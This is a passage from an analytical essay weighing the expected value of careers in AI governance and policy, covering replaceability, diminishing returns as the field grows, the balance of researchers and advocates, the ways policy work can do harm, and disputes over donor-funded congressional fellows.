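80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job, for the same reasons that Todd gave. People often argue that if hundreds of others want the job, the harm will happen whoever takes it. But a company that offers someone a job expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they may do more harm. High pay and rapid hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra employee probably adds to the total work done. Many people also believe that doing harm is wrong even if someone else would have done it.

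An expert quoted anonymously by 80,000 Hours defended taking such jobs to gain experience. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1 in 6,000, while the experience could make that person far more useful to safety later. But the case for policy careers depends on taking small fractions seriously, since only 1 entrant in 400 makes a difference in the running example. Someone who thinks that chance is worth a career can't dismiss a 1 in 6,000 share of work that they believe could end in catastrophe.

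A company policy job may affect AI development less directly than an engineering job, but it carries a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff often do useful work, including contributions to President Biden's executive order on AI, but their employer is helping to write rules that it and its competitors will have to follow. An employee who favours a rule that would make the company lose its lead can argue for it internally, but is unlikely to be asked to promote it in Congress. So even when the person hired has very different values from the runner-up, they may have little chance to act on those values.

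Moving into government later can also be harder than the 2023 guide suggests. Agencies and independent evaluators may distrust someone who still owns shares in a company they oversee, and some people stay at a company longer than they think they should because their pay rises with length of service. Fortune reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about the effect of such large financial incentives on the company's ability to keep people committed to its mission.

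Pay matters less in the choice between policy jobs than in the choice between policy and engineering. The *Opportunities Board* advertised a governance manager's job at Google DeepMind for $188,000 to $205,000 and a research fellowship at GovAI, a think tank, for $134,500 to $170,000. The midpoints differ by about $44,000, enough to save 11 lives a year if the higher earner donated it all.

Some people do move from AI companies to government. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites her as an example for current company staff and warns them that their expertise and influence "may disappear soon". That is a reason for them to consider government now. It also weakens the case for taking a first job at a company, because the advantages gained there may be worth less by the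 time the person leaves.

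## Diminishing returns as more people enter

Crowding differs from replaceability because the hundredth expert may add less than the tenth even if neither takes a job from someone else. Suppose a donor funds a new analyst position for every good applicant, so nobody is displaced. The first analyst briefs the committee office that most wants help with an AI bill, while the hundredth briefs an office that has already heard from five others or works on a proposal that the first ninety-nine thought less promising. In the formula, this mostly lowers *i*, the chance of changing a decision.

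### The logarithmic model

A common way to model crowding is to assume that every doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount. Going from 100 people to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step takes ten times as many people. The total risk reduction from a field of *N* people is

k × log₂(N)

where *k* is the reduction from one doubling. One more person adds about *k* ÷ (0.693 × *N*), since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

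If *k* is one percentage point, someone who joins a field of 200 lowers the risk by about 72 in a million, compared with about 7.2 in a million for someone who joins a field of 2,000. The table compares these figures with the average per person, which is the total reduction in risk since the field had one member, divided by its headcount.

| People in the field | Average per person | One more person | Expected American lives from one more |
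|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 382 in a million | 72 in a million | 23,800 |
| 500 | 179 in a million | 29 in a million | 9,500 |
| 2,000 | 55 in a million | 7.2 in a million | 2,400 |

Someone who used the average to decide whether to join would overestimate their contribution about fivefold in the smallest field and more than sevenfold in the largest.

The model breaks down after many doublings. If the risk is 10% and each doubling removes one percentage point, ten doublings would eliminate it. The Pennsylvania student's calculator avoids this by having each doubling remove 5% of the remaining risk. At a 10% risk, the next doubling removes half a percentage point, so one point is generous by that standard.

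All these figures are larger than the running example's 2.5 in a million, or 825 expected lives. In a field of 200, one more person is worth 29 times as much under the logarithmic model as in the running example. The field would need nearly 5,800 people before the logarithmic estimate fell to the running example's figure.

The gap arises partly because the two calculations include different things. The running example is a bottom-up estimate that counts only one person's effect on one important decision in one post. It leaves out anything else that person might do, such as training a colleague or improving a dozen minor rules. In the logarithmic model, which is top-down, *k* covers everything the field achieves by any route. That model also counts the newcomer as a whole extra person, whereas the running example halves the result to allow for what would have happened anyway.

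The rest of the gap comes from the inputs, which are guesses in both cases. In the running example, 200 entrants together lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, while in the logarithmic model, adding 200 people to a field of 200 lowers it by a full percentage point. Readers who find the second figure hard to believe can choose a smaller *k*, and those who think 0.05 points is far too little for doubling a profession can raise one of the running example's factors.

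### Dividing by the headcount

The student's 5% was based on a comment replying to another estimate of the value of a safety research career. That estimate gave alignment researchers as a group a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise have happened, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. The commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution per researcher. A community of 500 would surely have much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000, the commenter argued, so the second 500 people can't be worth as much as the first. The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of the number of researchers instead.

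The estimate's author accepted this and added a correction, based on how much lower the community's chance of success would be if it were half the size. Suppose the chance is 10% with 1,000 people and 8% with 500. Dividing 10% by the headcount gives 10 in 100,000 per person. On a logarithmic curve through the same two points, one more person adds 2.9 in 100,000. The author used an exponential curve, on which each newcomer adds a fixed percentage less than the one before, which gives 1.8 in 100,000.

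At 1,000 people, either curve is a large improvement on simple division, and it hardly matters which one we use. But at 4,000 people, the logarithmic curve still gives 0.7 in 100,000, while the exponential curve gives practically nothing.

Another participant replied that nobody knows the true curve, which could have odd bends or even get steeper. A brilliant researcher might have almost no chance of solving the problem alone, and seven doublings of the number of researchers might not help much if each added only a little. But the right hundred people in one organisation might solve it.

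This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure for *k*. It weakens the commenter's main point less, because the average impact equals the marginal impact only in special cases, such as when the curve is a straight line from zero. If the curve gets steeper, dividing total impact by the headcount understates what a newcomer adds.

### Is there room for 200?

80,000 Hours got its figure of 200 entrants, mentioned earlier, by dividing the 20 senior posts it wanted filled by a 10% chance of reaching one. It also wanted an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people, similar to the fields that study nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

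The estimate of 200 entrants depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of reaching a senior post. A 5% chance would raise it to 400, and a 20% chance would lower it to 100. Even if 10% is right, 200 entrants would produce 20 senior people only on average. If their chances are independent, there is nearly an even chance that fewer than 20 will succeed, and it would take about 280 entrants to be 95% sure of filling every post.

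Once the 20 posts are full, more entrants may improve the quality of the people in them but can't increase the number of posts filled. If 500 people compete for the 20 posts, the average chance of getting one falls to 4%, which lowers the estimate in the running example from 825 lives to 330.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that an ideal headcount ignores opportunity cost. It says that if enough people enter, the path might stop being a top option for the next person while remaining valuable. When it last revised the article, in July 2023, it thought the field was far from that point.

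The field has grown since. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the most detailed American count. In 2025 he sorted the staff of relevant organisations by job title, using the organisations' websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance, about 258 in all. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, relies on his count.

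He counted "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers, and communications and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and made what he called snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He did not publish the list because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check his count.

Green-Lowe's total can't be compared directly with 80,000 Hours' figure of 200, which referred to people heading for senior posts, mostly in government. He left out government employees, most professors and full-time students, people who recruit or raise funds for the field, and British organisations whose research is useful in Washington. The three British groups he names had a total of 64 research staff. His count therefore shows that the profession outside government has passed 200 people, but not how many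 people concerned about AI risk hold government jobs.

Fellowship numbers give a rough idea of how many people have entered. According to Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reproduced by Binghamton University, its network has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Some work on biotechnology and others are in think tanks, but this single programme, which began in 2022, has already trained half as many people as 80,000 Hours thought the whole path needed.

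McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 500 full-time staff working on policy, governance and advocacy in 49 organisations worldwide, up from about 100 people in 2022, or 2.3 doublings. If each doubling lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, those three years of growth would have lowered it by 2.3 points. Few people in the field would claim that much, which is some evidence that *k* is smaller.

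Even this count misses many people. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to the "gigantic literature" on AI governance in the social sciences. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between McAleese's two surveys. However, adding a label is easy, and many of these researchers may have little interest in catastrophic risk.

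McAleese estimates that the field grows about 30% a year in the long run, doubling every 2.6 years. Someone who starts a three-year law degree now would graduate into a field more than twice as large. Under the logarithmic model, one more person would then add less than half as much value as today. This is another disadvantage of slow routes into policy, even for someone who expects the important decisions to come late.

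Demand for the work may be growing faster still. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI by the middle of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The number was doubling about every five and a half months. Newly interested members need briefings and draft text, so the amount of useful work isn't fixed. But 39 members are only about 7% of Congress, and discussing a risk publicly doesn't commit them to acting on it.

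### Crowded queues and crowded work

Applicants for these jobs usually notice a different kind of crowding first, the number of other applicants. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that applications to AI safety programmes have increased many times over, while there are few jobs in carrying out policy and no comparable training route into lobbying.

Suppose 700 people apply for 35 fellowships one year and 2,100 apply the next. The chance of getting a place falls from 5% to 1.7%. For someone with no other way in, *a* falls by two-thirds, and the estimate in the running example drops from 825 lives to 275. But 35 fellows are still at work, each with as much to do as before. They may be slightly better, since the programme had more applicants to choose from.

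Suppose instead that the programme triples its places and 700 people apply. Each applicant's chance of a place rises to 15%, but the work can also become more crowded, because 105 fellows now look for offices that want an AI specialist and the last few may end up in offices that don't.

The queue for places also takes up applicants' time. If each of the 2,065 unsuccessful applicants spent 20 hours applying, together they spent about 23 working years on a process that gave 35 people a year's placement each, though they would have learned something useful in some of that time. More funded places would shorten the queue. But if the work itself is crowded, more places would make the crowding worse, and people would do better to look for a different kind of job.

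Policy roles can also attract many applicants and still be hard to fill. Senior officials told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find experienced and qualified AI staff, and 80,000 Hours thinks much of the demand is for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists. Recent politics graduates can't fill a vacancy for someone who has run a security team, however many of them apply. An experienced engineer may therefore face few competing applicants and join an area where few people already work.

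### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He thinks this is backwards, because researchers produce ideas, and companies change their behaviour only if someone persuades the government to act on those ideas.

He argues that on a building site with 1,000 workers, it makes sense for one to be a full-time surveyor, because the survey helps the other 999. If there are only two workers, both should build. Similarly, a paper that makes every advocate slightly more effective is worth much more when there are thousands of advocates than when there are 56.

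He describes the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates, one more advocate adds 3.6 times as much value as one more researcher. Moving about 73 researchers into advocacy would make the two groups equal in size and raise the total value by almost half.

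*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends between one and three advocates per researcher. The simple product supports only the lower figure. To get to three, we would have to assume that returns diminish much sooner for research than for advocacy. That is plausible if good proposals already exist but lack advocates. The essay's example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap measure that even the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned but that is still not mandatory.

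Job titles may exaggerate the imbalance, because many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allows for this by supposing that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That gives the equivalent of 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still nearly three to one. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, who were about to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting them as advocates would lower the original ratio to about 3.1 to one.

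A more serious objection is that the ideas may not be good enough yet. One reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* doubted that current best practices would be sufficient. If they aren't, more advocates would mostly spread inadequate proposals. The author replied that they had not claimed in the essay to know how to control a superintelligence, and that people would find out through incident reports and outside tests if existing methods were failing. The same reader still suspected that a decent share of researchers outside the top tier should move into advocacy, if they were reasonably good at it and had the opportunity.

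Research is also hard to separate from advocacy. A professional policy advocate who agreed with the essay described a trial by the Social Change Lab, in which about 3,500 people each read about one of eleven possible harms from AI. Job loss was the harm people most often raised unprompted, but it was among the weakest at making them willing to act, and extinction resonated least. An advocate who didn't know this could easily spend a year on the wrong message. By the logic of Green-Lowe's building site analogy, research that helps 56 advocates learn what works may be worth more than a fifty-seventh advocate.

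Green-Lowe and the essayist have both run organisations that do the kind of work they want more of, which the essayist acknowledges, asking readers to discount accordingly. The ratio is probably about right, since Green-Lowe's method was simple and he thinks the true figure is between three and four. Its implications for a particular person are less certain. Green-Lowe says the best advocates enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly tell what they are feeling, and that these traits are uncommon among researchers. Someone who is three times as good at research as at advocacy would lose most of the advantage by switching.

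### Places with fewer people

Crowding also depends on where the job is. 80,000 Hours describes state policy roles as less competitive than federal ones and the field there as "less saturated". State governments also move much faster than the federal government. 80,000 Hours recommends jobs in the legislatures, governors' offices and relevant agencies of large states, particularly California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. The disadvantage is that Congress might override state policies.

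A field with few people in it is attractive only if the decisions made there matter enough. If a state rule would lower the risk by a fifth as much as a federal one, but someone working on it is ten times as likely to change it, the state job is worth twice as much as the federal job. If that person is only three times as likely to change it, the state job is worth 60% as much.

*The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) makes a similar claim about work inside ministries and international bodies. It argues that people concerned about AI safety neglect this work because most public writing about strategy describes visible work, such as press campaigns and open letters. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the same author, estimates that fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend even part of their time on the United Nations, and that perhaps five people in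 France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks.

These are one person's impressions, and the author admits to knowing less about the United States. Insider work is also the hardest kind for outsiders to count. An official who quietly rewrites a minister's speech won't appear in a survey of websites, so more people may be working in the field than it seems.

The number of people taking part in a debate can overstate how crowded a particular subject is. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions to a consultation on AI governance. The essay's author searched them for exact phrases and concluded that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk. A reader who used an AI model to check each submission found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The author replied that only about nine of those described it in truly existential terms. By either count, more than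 1,400 submissions didn't raise the subject. Another submission on catastrophic risk would be easy to notice, though nobody has shown that such submissions change the outcome.

### When more people make each other more useful

In politics, each newcomer can add more than the one before, at least for a while, contrary to the logarithmic model's assumption that each always adds less.

Suppose a rule needs one informed person each in a committee, an agency and the White House. If each office has a 20% chance of having one, the chance that all three do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the field doubles and each chance rises to 40%, the combined chance rises eightfold, to 6.4%. Another doubling, to 80%, raises it to 51%. After that, extra people can add at most 49 points, and returns diminish again.

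Persuasion may work similarly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable amount. The author infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that officials act when several independent people tell them the same thing. If that is right, funders are wrong to reject a group because another already does the same work, since the second and third groups may make the first one effective. But the study concerned voters, and an adviser who urgently needs wording for a bill may respond very differently.

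How quickly returns diminish also depends on the size of the opposition. In 2025, Brussels had the equivalent of 890 full-time technology lobbyists, according to figures the essay cites, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Suppose each side's influence equals its share of the people lobbying on a bill. If 50 people want strict rules and 950 oppose them, the 50 have 5% of the influence, an average of 0.1 percentage points each. A fifty-first would add 0.095 points, so returns have barely diminished. If the numbers were reversed, one more person on the strict side would add only 0.005 points. This assumes that the industry doesn't respond by hiring more lobbyists, which it can easily afford to do.

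People who expect political will to transform the situation must also expect returns to increase at some point. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who thinks a strong international agreement and a slowdown could lower the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 19%. At one percentage point per doubling of the field, that would take 26 doublings, and a field of 500 people would have to grow to 34 billion. A change that large would have to come from a tipping point, such as a treaty or a sudden shift in what politicians think voters want. One more person could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on how close the field is to a tipping point, and nobody knows how close it is.

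Larger groups can also struggle to agree on what to ask for. Industry lobbyists mostly agree on wanting less regulation, while people worried about AI ask for audits, treaties, liability laws or a complete halt. The essay recommends that they copy the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to make a single demand. The campaign won a Nobel Peace Prize and secured a treaty, although the nuclear-armed states have not joined it. This supports coordinating the people already in the field before adding many more.

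The last reason to want a larger field is to have experts ready when a crisis makes new policy possible. Another reader of the essay suggested that plans are mostly useful after a shock, an idea associated with the economist Milton Friedman. The author partly agreed, but replied that governments pick up the plans whose supporters are already in place and trusted. Ogar posted the call for Horizon's rapid-response fellowship on 3 July 2026 with a deadline of 22 July, so only people who already knew the subject could apply.

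This justifies having more experts than ordinary work requires, but it doesn't mean that each one adds more than the last. Suppose a crisis is equally likely to need 20, 50, 200 or 1,000 experts. The government would certainly need the tenth expert. There is a 50% chance it would need the hundredth, and a 25% chance it would need the five-hundredth.

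## How policy work can do harm

An expert who is in government during a crisis can also make it worse. If H, the expected harm from a person's mistakes, is large enough, the world would have been safer had that person stayed out of government.

In the running example, the 5% has mostly been the chance that the official changes a decision for the better. Suppose instead that it is the chance of changing a decision at all, and that 60% of changes lower the risk while 40% raise it by the same amount. The official then saves 495 expected lives through good changes and loses 330 through bad ones, for a net gain of 165, a fifth of the original 825. If good and bad changes are equally common, the net effect is zero.

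| Share of changes that raise the risk | Net expected lives if good and bad changes are the same size | Net expected lives if bad changes are twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 660 | 578 |
| 25% | 413 | 206 |
| 40% | 165 | −165 |
| 50% | 0 | −413 |
| 60% | −165 | −660 |

When the expected effect of a policy career is negative, anything that makes someone a stronger candidate increases the expected harm. Doubling their chance of reaching an influential post doubles the expected loss, and so does doubling their chance of changing a decision there. Opportunity cost also matters more when the net effect is small. For example, if 40% of the changes someone makes do harm, subtracting the 150 lives they could have saved by donating $20,000 a year leaves a net benefit of only 15 lives from their policy career.

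Hardly anyone can tell which row of the table describes them. Distinguishing an official who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time would take nearly 200 decisions with known results, and most officials will never change one important decision about AI. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that they need to be comfortable with uncertainty about whether their work is doing good. Experts also disagree about which policies are good. Many people who take these jobs would consider a rule restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies a success, while Narayanan and Kapoor would consider it a mistake.

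### Mistakes in older safety policy

Officials can do harm by implying that a risk is under control. American regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings, which encouraged investors to treat a rating as a safety check. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Similarly, if a government tester misses a dangerous ability in an AI model, the developer may release the model more widely and ministers may turn to other subjects.

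A poor rule can also last for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at any dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed almost no danger, and Congress did not exempt pesticides until 1996. An AI law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could instead become too narrow, missing a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. 80,000 Hours points out that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report.

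A policy that reduces one risk can increase another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Likewise, an AI rule that delayed better vaccines could raise the risk from pandemics, so it might increase catastrophic risk overall even if it made AI safer.

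Warnings about a rival can speed up an arms race. In 1957 a committee of outside experts told President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon have a dangerous lead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in response. An analyst who wins funding for AI safety research by telling senators that China is ahead may lead them to spend much more on racing China than on safety.

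### Acting where others held back

In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish results suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard had persuaded several colleagues in America to keep similar work quiet. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and within days of its April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the military uses of uranium.

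Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result, and each acts if they estimate that the step's value is positive. Their estimates contain errors, so a harmful step goes ahead if just one person mistakes it for a good one, even if everyone else correctly thinks it harmful. If each person has a 10% chance of making that mistake, independently of the others, the chance that somebody takes the step is 41% with five people, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

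A growing field is therefore more likely to make this kind of mistake, even if its members are as careful as before. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each member becomes less willing to act alone, until the group does about as well as it would by deciding together. Members can do this by talking to the others, deferring to the majority, or asking why nobody else has taken the step.

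The curse also applies to blocking. If any one of ten officials can stop a good proposal, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it passes. Passing a law takes many people's agreement, so ordinary legislation probably suffers more from mistaken vetoes than from rash individuals. Acting alone is much easier outside the formal process, for example by leaking a document, announcing a position that reporters will attribute to the whole field, or offering a sceptical senator a compromise that other groups had agreed not to offer.

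### The dispute over outside-funded staff

The best-known accusation of harm concerns the funders of placement fellowships. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

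These fellows were close to important decisions. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

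Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That is not quite accurate, since the money came from a foundation, Open Philanthropy, and not from an AI company. But Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

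Open Philanthropy denied having any say in choosing, training or placing fellows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile summary of the Politico article, quotes the foundation's spokesman as saying that Horizon's founders began the programme as consultants to the foundation and then set up their own organisation. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon says that it pursues no particular policy goals, that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that the host office directs the fellow's work. The newspaper counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

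That record makes it hard to call Horizon a front for one party, but it doesn't rule out influence by the funder. A foundation can shape policy without giving instructions, by paying for people who already tend to agree with it. The same article reports that some fellows doubt the apocalyptic arguments about AI and have published essays criticising them. It also reports that another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

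AI companies were soon paying for congressional staff more directly. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices that autumn. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS. AAAS said that the companies had no part in choosing fellows or offices. Stretton replied that most people would worry if large banks funded staff who worked on the Banking Committee.

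Defenders of these programmes blame Congress for not paying for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that philanthropy had to step in after a "brain drain", though he also complained that fellows typically leave within a year or two. Travis Moore said he founded TechCongress because, as a congressional aide, he once had to ask a large technology company to explain a technology bill. Without fellows, offices would still need such explanations, and lobbyists would willingly provide them.

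Republicans took up the conflict-of-interest charge in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to four agencies about AI staff with outside funding (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, 2024). His letter to the Federal Trade Commission cites the Politico article in a footnote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Later that year, he asked the Justice Department to look into GovAI, the British think tank, and into whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

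The argument continued after President Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip export controls, moved from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the White House. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it each month, so in his case taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

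Meanwhile, industry groups were paying to influence staff whom Congress already employed. A technology non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws (Shaw, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, 2026). Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that a second group, whose members include many AI lobbyists, paid for trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. An aide on a three-day trip has less to gain from pleasing the sponsor than a fellow whose sponsor pays their whole salary, but the trip's sponsor has a more direct interest in the federal AI bill.

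### Undemocratic, or counterproductive?

One complaint about funded fellows is that the practice is undemocratic. Critics argue that a billionaire who pays for a representative's AI adviser gets a voice in lawmaking that other citizens don't have, even if every fellow gives excellent advice. This objection is hard to include in a calculation of expected lives saved, and someone who holds it strongly may treat it as a limit on what people should do to reduce risk. The best reply is that elected members choose their fellows, direct their work and can ignore their advice. Disclosing the funding and giving Congress more money for permanent staff would both help address the complaint.

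The other complaint is that the practice backfires. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in the same Politico article that the focus on catastrophe would lead to licensing rules that only a few rich companies could meet, and so entrench their dominance. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would avoid some of that problem, because small companies don't build such models. A backlash against the fellows could also discredit the good ideas they propose.

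One placement can damage everyone else's work by causing a scandal. Suppose 100 funded staff would each save 825 lives in expectation, and a scandal would cut everyone's chance of changing a decision by a twentieth. The scandal would reduce the expected number of lives saved by about 4,100, as many as five of the staff would save. A placement with more than a one in five chance of causing it would therefore do more harm than good, even if the person did the job perfectly.

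The evidence that the fellowships have backfired is mixed. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that allies of people who want faster AI development pointed out to the media the influence on Democratic staff of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The fellowships gave these allies an example to cite. But offices in both parties kept accepting fellows, and Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest. Even without the fellows, companies facing expensive rules would have fought those rules.

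### Becoming one party's cause

If voters and politicians come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party has a reason to oppose it whatever its merits. 80,000 Hours lists this first among the ways to do accidental harm in government. The harm could be especially great until January 2029, because overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers and therefore many Republican votes.

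In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked the people it blamed for the idea. Gold reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*). The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). David Sacks suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the subject, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

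Effective altruists are an easy target for a Republican administration, since about 70% of those in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites were left-leaning. Recruiting conservatives may not solve the problem. Humans First, a campaign for careful AI regulation, brought Trump supporters and left-wing organisers together in March 2026, then relaunched a month later as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some on the right suspected that its conservatism was a disguise, because the group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer said that the group had separated from the centre before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

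Voters have not divided in the same way. In a September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought this almost certain. The same month, FedScoop reported on a letter from House members of both parties asking for a response to AI "warning shots".

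The election money also crossed party lines. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation, started in August 2025 with around $100 million, much of it from technology investors and OpenAI's president. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and over two-fifths of it went to the New York race that Alex Bores entered.

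Bores lost that primary in June, although Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future just over $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First could have gained at most the difference between two sympathetic candidates. In November, most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Neither side has shown that it can punish politicians who disagree with it, which may leave members freer to decide for themselves.

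Politicians can also change their minds more than once. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI, but a year later was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. In between, IBM, Meta and others had been lobbying against the warnings. In July 2026, Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. A backlash can therefore fade, but it may still delay legislation by years.

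### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a deeper version of the worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything a person does has consequences that last for centuries. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore which children are born. Greaves thinks we can ignore effects like these when we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, because the possibilities cancel out.

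Possible benefits and harms don't cancel so neatly when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Chip export controls, for example, may slow a dangerous competitor and buy time for safety work, or they may push China to build its own chip industry and make an agreement less likely. In the running example, if someone can say only that between 30% and 70% of the changes they make will raise the risk, their estimate runs from 330 lives saved to 330 lost. Choosing the midpoint, zero, hides that they have no good reason to prefer it to the other numbers in that range.

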